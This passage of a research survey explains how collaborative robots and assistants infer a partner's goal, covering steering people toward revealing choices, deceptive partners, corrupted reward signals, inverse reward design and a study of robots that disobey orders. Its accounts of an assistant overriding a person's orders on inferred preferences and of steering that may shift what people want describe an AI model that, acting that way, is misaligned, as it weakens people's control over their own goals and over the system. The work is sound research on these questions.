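An assistant can also use its influence over a partner to learn what they want. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have a robot steer people towards "critical decision points", which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. They measure how revealing a situation s is, after a history H, by

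M(s, H) = Σ D(π_i(· | s, H), π_j(· | s, H)), summed over all pairs of goals i and j

π_i gives the probabilities of the person's next action under goal i, and D measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ.

At the start of the small block game, R is on top of B. The partner will pick up R first whether they want BED or RED, so D is zero and the assistant learns nothing by watching. If the assistant first moves R to the table, the partner's next move reveals the word, because they will pick up B for BED and R for RED. The assistant's move also adds no work for the partner, since it cuts BED from four actions to two and leaves RED at two.

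Ghose and colleagues' robot works in a similar way when it cooks. It prefers steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, and these run out until the person has to do something distinctive. It looks up to four steps ahead and balances how general its actions are against how much they should change its belief. In simulations with 30 recipes, which needed 18.7 steps on average, the pair took the following number of extra steps:

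| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering towards decision points | 0.70 |
| Choosing actions for the information they should give | 7.02 |
| Steering without regard to earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Updating the belief without steering | 11.0 |

The researchers also tested each half of the method alone. A robot that only tried to change its belief guessed the recipe poorly. One that only preferred general actions guessed it well but wasted more steps. In this task, holding back from specific actions seems to have helped reveal the goal more than actively looking for information did.

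They also tested steering in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot had to work out which route a hider was following. When a researcher controlled the hider, a real robot using steering caught it in 27 time steps on average, while two simpler strategies took 39 and 24 steps longer.

The gain in speed is large, but the study can't show whether steering changes what people want. The simulated cooks each followed one of the 30 recipes, made no mistakes and never changed their goal. They also couldn't stop and watch the robot, as a real cook could, or repeat a step, so they had to reveal their recipe once the shared steps ran out.

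One of the two trials with a real robot arm shows how steering might shape a goal. The researcher who played the cook was making a parfait with nuts and chocolate, and the robot mistakenly fetched strawberries and blueberries as well. The researcher had a fixed recipe and left the berries out. An ordinary cook with berries within reach might have added them, which would have made the robot's wrong guess correct.

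Even the harmless-looking move in the block game carries some of this risk. Before the assistant moved R to the table, BED took two more actions than RED, and afterwards they took the same number. A partner who slightly preferred BED but was going to spell RED because it was quicker might now switch, and would probably be glad of the change. Putting R onto E would be about as informative, because a partner who wants BED would usually take R off, but it would also leave a finished RED that they might accept. When two moves are equally informative, the assistant should therefore choose the one that leaves every likely word at least as easy to build as before.

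Researchers could measure the remaining risk by asking each cook to write down a dish before the robot's first move, then comparing how often cooks make a different dish with and without steering.

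## Reading a partner who errs, misleads, adapts or changes their mind

An assistant can misread its partner's moves even if it doesn't treat its own moves as evidence. Most of the observation models described so far assume that the partner heads efficiently for one fixed goal, with occasional random lapses. Real partners also plan badly, hide what they want, choose moves for the assistant's benefit and switch goals halfway. Each of these behaviors needs a different observation model, and each model has drawbacks.

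### Bad planning is different from random noise

The usual way to allow for a partner's mistakes is to give each move a probability that falls exponentially with the value it loses, as Fisac and colleagues' drone did. The probability of a mistake then depends only on how much value it loses, which can lead the assistant to infer the wrong word.

Suppose THER is already stacked, and M, O, F and A are on the table. The partner wants MOTHER and puts M on O. If a pick-up and a put-down together count as one move, MOTHER will take four moves in total instead of two, because M has to come off before O can go on T. FATHER would take three instead of two, because putting M on O would only waste a move. The two words are otherwise symmetrical, so with β set to 1, the noise model makes this move e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under FATHER as under MOTHER. A belief of 0.5 in each word becomes 0.73 for FATHER.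 A person watching would probably guess MOTHER, because it has M on top of O.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, proposed a model that can explain such mistakes. It treats the partner as someone who plans only so far ahead. The partner examines a limited number of possible states, carries out a partial plan towards a promising one, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random from one round of planning to the next. The search is random too, and the probability of looking at state s next is proportional to

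exp(−(c(s) + h(s, g)) / γ)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to goal g, and γ sets how random the search is. Suppose h counts the conditions of the word that don't hold yet. To a partner who wants MOTHER and looks one move ahead, M on O then seems as good as O on T, since each satisfies one condition. M on O satisfies no condition of FATHER, so the move counts as evidence for MOTHER.

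Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) infers a partner's goal by keeping a set of simulated partners, each with its own goal and partial plan. It extends a plan only when the real partner has moved past the end of that plan, and gives more weight to simulations that match what the partner did. SIPS can also recognise a goal that the partner has made impossible. In one of the paper's puzzles, an agent uses a key to get closer to a blue gem without first collecting the other keys it needs, and can then never reach the gem. SIPS still inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem. Ramírez and Geffner's method can't do this because it assumes that the goal is always achievable.

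In a 2020 pilot study, eight people watched ten such puzzles and guessed the goal while watching. SIPS's estimates correlated with their average guesses at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a noise model. In a block-stacking test with five words, SIPS gave the true word an average probability of 0.83 halfway through, compared with 0.29 for a noise model that had access to the test sequences in advance. But at that point the two ranked the true word first about equally often (84% and 80%), and after three quarters of the moves the noise model ranked it first more often (96% against 91%). SIPS's main advantage in this test was therefore in giving the right word a high probability sooner. The data also favoured SIPS, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect sequences with the same kind of limited planner that SIPS assumes.

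SIPS took about 21 seconds to start the block-stacking problems and another 2.5 seconds for each new observation. The standard noise model, without advance access to the sequences, took 687 seconds to start but only 0.27 seconds per observation. SIPS was much faster overall, but still slow for a game in which people move every few seconds.

A model of bad planning also has to match how the partner plans. When simulated players judged their progress by counting satisfied conditions, like the partner who put M on O, SIPS ranked the true word first in only 43% of problems after three quarters of the moves. SIPS modeled players as using a better estimate of the remaining distance. The figure was 87% when players did use that estimate, and 73% for moves by five human volunteers.

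### A partner who hides the goal

A partner may also deliberately lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. Some visitors in 2019 may have done this to test the assistant, and other people might do it for privacy. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina studied how someone moving across a map can hide their destination. They distinguished two strategies, simulation (showing something false) and dissimulation (hiding the truth).

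Masters and Sardina called a step deceptive if the true goal is not yet more probable than every alternative. This depends on the observer's belief, not on intent. In the small block game, putting R on A was a deceptive step for a partner who wanted BED, although they lost nothing by it and may not have meant to mislead anyone. The deception ended when they picked up B. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarises two of their other findings. Every path has a last deceptive point, even if it is the starting point, and there is a radius around the goal within which deception is no longer worthwhile. Someone hiding FATHER from an assistant that considers MOTHER equally likely can build THER without revealing anything, but the next letter reveals the word.

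An assistant can allow for deception by adding a probability d that the partner is misleading it. Say that the word is BED or RED. An open partner makes a move that points to their own word with a probability of 0.8, and a misleading partner does so with a probability of 0.2. If nobody misleads, a move that points to BED multiplies the odds in favour of BED by 4. If one partner in five misleads throughout the game, the first such move multiplies the odds by only

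(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.68 / 0.32 ≈ 2.1

Observing more moves doesn't solve the problem, because any number of moves that point to BED fit a misleading partner who wants RED exactly as well as an open partner who wants BED. From equal priors, the belief in BED can therefore never exceed 0.8, and if half of all partners mislead, it stays at 0.5. An assistant that allows for deception also has to doubt every honest partner.

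Most research on deceptive paths studies how to deceive an observer. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) still models a passive observer that expects optimal paths. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered single encounters, and it lets the observer update its recognition model after each episode. An observer that learns over a series of games could estimate d for each partner, but only if it finds out afterwards what the partner's true goal was.

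### What an agent can learn from corrupted signals

The cap of 0.8 came from assuming that most partners are open. A theorem from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, shows what happens without any such assumption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, considered an agent that sees a possibly false reward in each state:

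observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

The corruption function C_s can turn any true reward into any observed one. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and always reports the maximum. If the robot knows only that some rewards may be false, it can't tell whether the high reading in the shower is faulty or all the other readings are.

Everitt and colleagues measured performance by regret, the difference between the true reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. They assumed that rewards lie on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1, and that any reward function and any corruption function could be the real one. Under these assumptions, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

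The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards identical. The agent loses in one world whatever it gains in the other, and it cannot tell from its observations which world it is in. Suppose building BED is worth 1 and RED is worth 0, or the reverse, and both cases produce the same signals. An assistant that always builds BED over 100 games has a regret of either 0 or 100. If it builds each word half the time, its regret is 50 in both cases, and no strategy has a lower worst case.

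Learning is possible only if the corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the designers can guarantee that some states are not corrupt, and that at most q of the others are. Even then, agents that update a belief by Bayes' rule could have nearly the worst possible regret, because the only evidence about each state came from that state itself. If an agent observed a high reward in a corrupt state, no other evidence could contradict it.

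The situation improves if the agent can learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking somebody in the kitchen about the shower. If at most q sources can be wrong, then the majority is right whenever there are more than 2q of them. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true rewards in a finite expected time if every state has either more than 2q sources or one that is guaranteed to be right, and the agent can get from any state to any other. If one source may be corrupt, the agent therefore needs three, because if it had only two and they disagreed, it could tell that something was wrong but not which one to believe.

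This result applies to an assistant that infers goals only by analogy. The theorem is about false reward readings, where the error depends on the state in which the agent receives them. A partner's moves aren't reward readings, and the assistant needs an observation model to learn anything from them. Everitt and colleagues also say that people who act irrationally probably call for different assumptions. In one of their examples, which is close to the assistant's position, a robot in an assistance game systematically misperceives what a person does in one state and concludes that the person prefers that state. No evidence from the other state can correct it, so it stays in the wrong state and suffers the maximum regret.

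The argument for using several sources carries over reasonably well if the same cause can't corrupt most of them. Suppose an assistant has three sources about the partner's word, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least two sources are wrong only 2.8% of the time. If one cause makes all three wrong at once, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so the extra sources add nothing. A deceptive partner controls both their moves and what they say, so these aren't independent sources. A copy of the card from the game's organiser would be a better third source.

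### The limit on what one move can tell

A cooperative partner might choose informative moves to help the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac showed why this can fail if the assistant assumes that its partner acts as though alone. The problem arises when the best moves for the partner's true goal are also among the best moves for a rival goal.

Let b be the assistant's initial belief in the true goal, with the remaining 1 − b on the rival. Suppose there are k equally good best moves under the true goal and m under the rival, with k no larger than m. A perfectly rational partner, for whom β is infinite, chooses at random among the best moves. A particular move that is best for both goals then has a probability of 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. Bayes' rule gives

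b′ = (b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m) = mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

The new belief is less than 1 unless b was already 1. When k equals m, the assistant learns nothing from the move. Making the partner more rational doesn't help, since the calculation already assumes perfect rationality.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks. They have put one block on top of another. The squat shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one more on top and one at the side. A person who wants the squat shape has one good move, so k = 1. A person who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so m = 2. If the robot's belief in the squat shape is 0.25 and the person puts a block at the side, the belief rises to

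(2 × 0.25) / (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75) = 0.4

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape, which is the wrong one. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. The person cannot get the squat shape with either move. The same happens whenever the initial belief b in the squat shape is below 1/3, because the updated belief, 2b/(1 + b), is then less than 0.5.

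Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is the reasoning described earlier, in which the assistant interprets each move as one chosen by a person who anticipates how a simple assistant would read it. To see why this separates the two shapes, suppose each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each wrongly placed block loses 1. The simple robot usually follows its belief but sometimes picks the other move, with its own rationality coefficient set to 1. These are the average points the person can expect from each first move when the belief in the squat shape is 0.25:

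| Shape the person wants | Side block first | Top block first |
|---|---|---|
| Squat | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A person building the tall shape alone has no reason to prefer either move. But a person who expects the robot to respond will put the block on top, because the robot is then more likely to place the last block correctly. A side block is therefore evidence for the squat shape. If the person always chooses the better option in this table, the robot's belief in the squat shape rises from 0.25 to 1 after a side block.

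This works only if the person chooses consistently. If the person's own β is 5, the same formulas give a belief of 0.86 after a side block, and the robot builds the right shape. If β is 1, the belief reaches only 0.40, and the robot still builds the wrong one. The lower the initial belief in the true goal, the more consistent the person has to be.

Every goal also needs at least one move that is best for that goal alone, and signalling must not slow the task down. If the partner has five possible moves and the list contains 20 words, not every word can have its own move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work moves that only narrow the list. They calculated the robot's beliefs for many starting points but didn't test the method with people.

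### Whether to assume that the partner is teaching

The remedy assumes that people choose their moves with the robot's interpretation in mind. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, warned that this is the riskier assumption. They call a person literal if they simply pursue the goal and pedagogic if they also try to teach the robot what it is. A literal robot assumes a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one. Write U(H, R) for the score that a person and a robot share, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Milli and Dragan proved that, whatever the task,

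U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So if the robot misjudges its partner, it should err by taking a pedagogic person literally rather than by treating a literal person as pedagogic.

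The shape-building task illustrates this. Suppose a quarter of partners want the squat shape, and a literal partner who wants the tall one starts with either block half the time. The literal robot always ends up building the tall shape, while the pedagogic robot takes a side block to mean squat and a top block to mean tall. They finish the right shape with these probabilities:

| Robot | Literal partner | Pedagogic partner |
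|---|---|---|
| Literal | 75% | 75% |
| Pedagogic | 62.5% | 100% |

The pedagogic robot is better overall if more than a third of partners are pedagogic. Milli and Dragan's data suggest that the proportion depends heavily on what people think they are doing. The data come from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, any of which could be safe or lose them points. Some were told only to score points. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. The pedagogic model was the better fit for 70% of the people with a learner, but for only about 10% of those without one.

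Milli and Dragan then had both robots infer which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 30% who didn't fit the pedagogic model can't fully account for this, because in simulations with that mixture the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. The people must also have departed from the model in other ways that affected the pedagogic robot more.

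Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's routes much better than a model of either alone, yet a robot that used it inferred the safe colours no better. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small numerical example, in which one observation model makes nine observed actions four times as probable as another does. But when each is used in Bayes' rule, the first gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.125, and the second gives them 0.148. A good model for inference has to get the differences between goals right, and a model can predict behaviour well without doing so. Researchers who fit an observation model should therefore test both how well it predicts moves and how well it recovers known goals.

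Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot which expects teaching gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the table, the literal robot fails only partners who want the squat shape, and they can do nothing to prevent it. The pedagogic robot fails partners who want the tall shape but start with the side block, and they can avoid this by starting at the top. The reply is convincing for a partner who plays repeatedly and can learn the convention from one bad result, but weaker for a visitor who plays once and doesn't know that the order of the blocks matters.

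### Noticing that the goal has changed

The models of bad planning, deception and teaching all assume that the partner keeps the same goal. The standard way to relax this assumption, which NOPA also uses, is to add a probability P(g′ | g) that the goal changes from g to g′. Before each new move, the assistant updates its belief to

b⁻(g′) = Σ b(g) · P(g′ | g), summed over every candidate g

Suppose the assistant's belief is 0.99 for BED and 0.01 for RAT when the partner switches to RAT. Each of the partner's next two moves has a probability of 0.8 under RAT and 0.05 under BED. Assuming the partner's goal is fixed, the assistant's belief in RAT rises to 0.14 after the first move and 0.72 after the second. If the assistant instead assumes a 5% chance of a switch before each move, the belief rises to 0.50 and then 0.94.

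However, the assistant also overreacts to mistakes. If a partner who still wants BED makes one slip that looks like a move towards RAT, its belief in RAT jumps to 0.50 instead of 0.14. A higher probability of switching makes the assistant quicker to notice a real change but more easily misled by a partner's mistakes.

The cooking robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for the point where the cook's actions stop fitting a single recipe, then decides which earlier actions to keep as evidence, rather than letting all old evidence fade. It has a list of recipes and a large collection of possible ways to cook each one. It tracks up to three possible sets of relevant actions, and after every action by the cook, it checks whether the actions in each set could all belong to one recipe. If none of the sets fits any recipe, it infers that the cook has changed their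 mind.

The robot then has to work out which earlier actions still matter. It ranks them by generality (how often they occur in the collection) and removes the least general ones until the rest fit a recipe together. It adds the newest action and looks for matching recipes. For example, if a cook who has fetched berries and switched on the blender then pours yogurt into a glass, the blender would be the natural action to discard. Fetching berries would still be useful evidence, since a parfait can need them too. The robot then plans ahead from each set it has kept and steers the cook towards a decision point, as described earlier.

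Ghose and colleagues tested the method in simulated cooking with 30 recipes. A cook could start with any recipe and switch to any other, which gave 870 pairs. A run took 28.7 steps on average if the cook made no mistakes. The cook never switched in one condition, switched once in another, and in a third switched once and made a mistake with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The robot estimated the probability of each recipe with a classifier trained on 300,000 action sequences, which identified the recipe correctly in 86.8% of test cases. The robot took 2–5 seconds to choose an action.

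Ghose and colleagues mainly compared their robot with a 2018 method that uses a switching probability like the one above. They report that their robot identified the new recipe sooner after a switch, stopped making wrong guesses earlier and wasted fewer steps, whether or not the cook made mistakes. When the cook never switched, both methods usually made their last wrong guess around the middle of the run. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from discarding old evidence, because the new robot also steered the cook towards actions that would reveal the recipe, while the older method only watched. Testing a version that steered the cook but kept all the evidence would have separated the two effects.

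The researchers also tried both methods on a real robot, with one of themselves as the cook. The cook switched from making a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait, and the new method detected the switch when yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender. The older method didn't recover until the last step. This was one demonstration of a single switch, which the cook had planned in advance and made without mistakes.

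The method can't detect a change while the cook's actions still fit a single recipe. In the block game, if a partner started on MOTHER and then decided on OTHER, every move would still fit MOTHER. If the cook switches to a dish that isn't on the list, the robot will probably notice that something has changed, but it then removes evidence until the rest fits a listed recipe.

As in the study of steering, the simulated cooks couldn't repeat an action. In the small block game, that rule would exclude the clearest sign that a partner has changed their mind, which is putting B down and picking up R again after already moving R out of the way to build BED.

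## Judging whether the partner's goal is well chosen

An assistant can interpret every one of the partner's moves correctly and still help with a bad goal. The partner may want something that nobody can build. They may also have chosen the goal because they misunderstand what the assistant will do or are mistaken about the task, as when a partner misreads a card that says BED and spells RED.

### When the partner can't have everything

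A planner that finds no plan shows that the goal as a whole is impossible, but not which part to give up. Oversubscription planning handles this by treating the goal as a list of wishes, each with a value. Each action uses some of a limited resource, and the planner looks for the plan that achieves the most value within that limit.

Suppose the partner wants BED (5 points), RAT (3 points) and RED (4 points) on the table at the same time. There is one block for each letter, and the blocks start in the usual pairs, with E on D, A on T and R on B. RED can't be on the table at the same time as either of the other words, because it shares R with RAT and both E and D with BED.

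| Words | Actions needed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| RAT | 2 | 3 |
| RED | 2 | 4 |
| BED | 4 | 5 |
| BED and RAT | 4 | 8 |
| RED with either of the others | No plan | – |

With time for four actions, the best choice is BED and RAT, since R has to move off B anyway and can go onto A. With time for only two or three, the best choice is RED, which isn't part of the four-action plan.

If each condition's value is the probability that the partner wants it, the same method would have let the 2019 assistant resolve the conflict between MOTHER and FATHER by choosing the more likely word. But adding up these values assumes that achieving part of a goal earns part of the points. A partner who wants BED may get nothing from E on D alone, so assigning values to whole words is often better.

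Without any values, a planner can still list the maximal achievable subsets, meaning achievable sets of conditions that become impossible if any other condition is added. Here they are BED with RAT, and RED alone. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) finds such sets by removing one condition at a time from an impossible goal until the rest is achievable. Somebody still has to choose among the results, and the search can be slow because n conditions have 2ⁿ subsets.

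### Requests based on a mistake about the assistant

People choose what to ask for by imagining what the assistant will do, and they may imagine it wrongly. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for tea. The user expects good tea, but the robot takes the nearest leaves, the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user also explains that making the tea involves fetching a ladder, climbing it, taking the good leaves and brewing them. The robot can't follow this plan because it can't climb ladders, but the plan still contains information about what the user wants.

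Their definition uses two models of the task. The robot has its own initial state I^R and domain model D^R (its available actions and their effects), and the user has beliefs about both, I^H and D^H. The stated goal is G^H, and everything the user actually wants is G\*. T(π, I, D) is the state that results from carrying out plan π. The stated goal is misaligned if there is a plan π for which

T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊇ G^H, but T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊉ G\*

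A request is misaligned if the robot could do what the user said without doing what the user wanted. This definition is strict because a single plan that does this is enough, even if the robot would never choose it. Most everyday requests are probably misaligned in this sense.

To recover G\*, the robot simulates the user's plan in the user's model. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the plan would achieve G\* in that model, so G\* must be some part of the final state the user expects. If the robot can bring about that entire state another way, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it asks about one condition at a time, for example whether the user would mind if the ladder stayed unused. It avoids asking "is that all you want?" because people don't think to mention things they take for granted.

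The order of the questions depends partly on the probability that each condition f belongs to the goal:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β · |C(π^H) − C(π_f)|)

C(π^H) is the cost of the user's plan, and C(π_f) is the cost of the cheapest plan, in the user's model, for the stated goal plus the condition f. Suppose the user's plan takes eight steps, but they believe that tea from the nearest leaves would take four. With β set to 1, "the tea contains water" gets a weight of e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, because a four-step plan would achieve it too. Using good leaves takes all eight steps, so that condition gets a weight of 1. It explains why the user chose the longer plan.

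A used ladder would also explain the extra steps, so Mechergui and Sreedharan's formula can't distinguish what the user wants from how they expected to get it. *Distill* (2026) addresses this by asking users, for each action in their instructions, whether they care about the action itself or only its result.

The robot also considers how likely each answer is to end the questioning. It stops and reports that no plan exists if the user insists on something it can't achieve, alone or together with the earlier requests. It also stops once it has a plan that satisfies everything the user has said yes to and everything it hasn't asked about. The low weight for water therefore does no harm, since the tea will contain water unless the user says water doesn't matter.

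Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They deleted one condition from each goal before giving it to the robot, and made the user's model wrong by deleting some preconditions and effects. In 13 problems, the robot didn't need to ask any questions because it could reproduce the whole expected state. In the five block-stacking problems, the method saved few questions, with the robot asking, for example, an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7. In one planetary rover problem, it cut the number of questions from 55 to 29, which is still a lot for a user to answer. The simulated user also answered every question correctly, and the robot knew exactly what the user falsely believed.

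Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave language models similar problems, along with the user's plan and both versions of the task. In their first experiment, they asked the models to name all of the user's goals. No model asked a question first, which is unsurprising given that instruction. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, named every hidden condition without adding false ones in 15–56% of problems, depending on the type of task, and in 27% of the block-stacking problems. In a second experiment, they told the models to ask questions, and a language model that knew the goal answered them. This greatly improved results for some types of task.

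Changing the surroundings can make questions unnecessary. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a user who asks a greenhouse robot to water some plants, expecting it to use a watering can. The robot uses a hose, splashes the heat lamps and starts a fire. The paper defines goal state divergence as the set of facts that are true in either the expected final state or the actual one, but not in both. If a partner expects the assistant to leave object R on object A and it leaves R on the table, the divergence contains three facts: R is on A, R is on the table, and A has nothing on it.

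When the assistant doesn't know which plan the person has in mind, it can calculate the largest and smallest divergence over all plans. Sikes and colleagues then look for the smallest changes to the environment, such as removing the hose, that keep both numbers below chosen limits. If the largest possible divergence is zero, nothing about the outcome can surprise the person. If it is above zero, it is a poor guide to danger, because a fire counts no more than a misplaced watering can.

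### Wishes that seem too obvious to mention

Sometimes the partner gives no plan. Suppose a partner wants both BED and RAT, but believes the assistant can move only B and R and can't put a block on the bare table. They therefore think R has to go onto A before B can go onto E, so they ask only for BED. But the assistant can use the table, so it may put R there and build BED without RAT.

Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path to the goal passes through it. They assume that a user's unstated wishes, or implicit subgoals, are bottlenecks in the user's own model of the task, because people don't ask for what they think will happen anyway. In one example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum and expects to see the river and the city centre on the way, but the assistant sends them by metro.

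The robot starts with a set of models that the user might have. To test whether a state is a bottleneck in one of them, it gives the state a penalty larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best route still has a positive value, there is a way around the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck. The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the models and checks which of them it can actually visit on the way to the goal.

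It asks first about any bottleneck that it can't reach at all. If the user wants one of those, no acceptable plan exists and further questions are pointless. It then chooses each question s to minimise the expected total cost of the questions:

Q(s) = C(s) + P(s) · V(yes) + (1 − P(s)) · V(no)

C(s) is the cost of asking, P(s) is the probability that s is a subgoal, and V is the expected cost of the remaining questions after each answer. V is zero once the robot can visit all the remaining candidates and known subgoals together, or once it is certain that the robot can't satisfy the user. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about the unreachable states first is optimal.

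In simulated mazes with 64 positions, a robot using the method asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In a layout of four connected rooms, the method did not reduce the number of questions. Preparing the questions for either layout took more than five minutes.

Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single targeted question. Most people (68.5%, p = 0.009) chose the second. The preference was significant for a tour guide, where the first robot asked 22 questions, but not for an office assistant, where it asked only five. The researchers had told participants what to want, so the study is better evidence that people dislike being asked many questions than that the method finds their own hidden wishes.

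The method's proof assumes users always answer correctly, but only 68% of participants' answers matched those that led to the best execution. Tulli and colleagues take these errors as evidence that people have hidden assumptions about the task. If so, those assumptions can also distort the answers the robot depends on.

### A stated objective as evidence

An objective can also fail because its author wrote it for different circumstances. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function gives no useful score for it, and the robot may drive into it. The paper suggests that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, taking into account the setting she designed it for.

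Their observation model assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well where they expect the robot to operate:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the stated objective, w is the true one, and M̃ is the setting the designer had in mind. A robot following w̃ in M̃ would take the path ξ, and φ(ξ) lists that path's features. E[w · φ(ξ)] is therefore how well the robot would do, on average, by the true objective. Bayes' rule then turns this into a belief about w.

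For example, suppose a partner tells the assistant to finish BED as fast as possible, which is worth 10 points. A glass of water now stands in the gripper's way, and going around it costs 2 points. The assistant doesn't know whether the partner cares about the glass. If they do, knocking it over costs 10. The partner could have given either this instruction or a longer one that told the assistant to avoid the glass. With β set to 1, the probability that they would give the short instruction is as follows:

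| Partner's attitude to the glass | No glass when they gave the instruction | Glass already there |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Cares | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

If there was no glass at the time, both instructions would have led to the same behaviour, so the choice between them isn't evidence either way, and an assistant that started with even odds should keep them. If the glass was already there, the short instruction is strong evidence that the partner doesn't care, and the assistant's probability of that rises above 0.999. An assistant that took the instruction literally would be certain in both cases.

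The assistant's belief about whether the partner cares still has to affect the plan. With even odds, going straight is worth 5 points on average and going around is worth 8. If the assistant thinks there is only a 10% chance that the partner cares, going straight has the higher average, at 9 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the path with the best worst case, which goes around the glass at either probability.

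In their simulated grid worlds, this robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that maximised the stated reward, even when it had no label for lava and had to work from raw sensor readings. But planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold. For the method to work, the objectives the robot considers must include the true one, or something close to it, and the robot must know the setting for which the designer wrote the reward.

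Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object that there may be no true reward to recover when the designer misunderstands the robot's world. They describe a designer who has mixed up two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward that looks right to the designer makes the robot press the wrong switch. They conclude that a robot should recover which states the designer expects it to reach or avoid, because these expectations make sense in both the designer's model of the world and the robot's.

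The argument is correct for their formal model, but the example depends on how that model assigns rewards. Rewards attach to actions, and the robot can't act once it reaches an end state, so it can earn a reward only by pressing a switch. A reward for ending up in the safe state would work in both the supervisor's model and the real one. The example therefore shows why it is better to specify outcomes than actions, but not that confused people have no consistent objective.

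### When obeying does worse than inferring

If a stated objective is only evidence, an assistant might sometimes do better by disobeying. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed a robot that receives an order in every round. It can carry out the order, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate the person's preferences and choose the action that suits them best. They measure the benefit of the second approach by the autonomy advantage:

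Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

A robot that has a correct model and acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences provably never has a negative Δ. Its Δ is zero in every round only if it always obeys, and always obeying is the best policy only when the person is perfectly rational.

Suppose a partner wants BED in every game but orders RED by mistake one time in five. An obedient assistant builds the right word in 80% of games. An assistant that follows the majority of the orders so far builds it with probability 0.90 after three orders and 0.94 after five, and eventually ignores every mistaken order.

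A missing feature can reverse this. Suppose the partner wants BED when the card is blue, which happens in 60% of games, and RED when it is red. Mistakes are as common as before, but the assistant's model doesn't include the card's colour. The assistant hears BED in 56% of games, infers that the partner prefers BED and says RED by mistake, and so always builds BED. It is now right in 60% of games, while an obedient assistant is still right in 80%.

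Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where each preference depended on ten features. Robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient robots. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than obedient robots. Designers should therefore err towards including too many features.

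The simulated robots used maximum likelihood estimation, without a prior, to find the preferences that made a person's orders most probable. Such a robot obeys the person's first order unless no possible preferences would justify it. Its behavior also stays the same if it is wrong about how often the person makes random mistakes, whereas the theoretically optimal robot's behavior may change.

The robot can use the first orders to test whether its model is missing features. It obeys for the first ten rounds or so, and calculates what it would have done in each round if that round's order had been its only evidence. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test removed much of the harm from missing features and did little harm when the model was complete.

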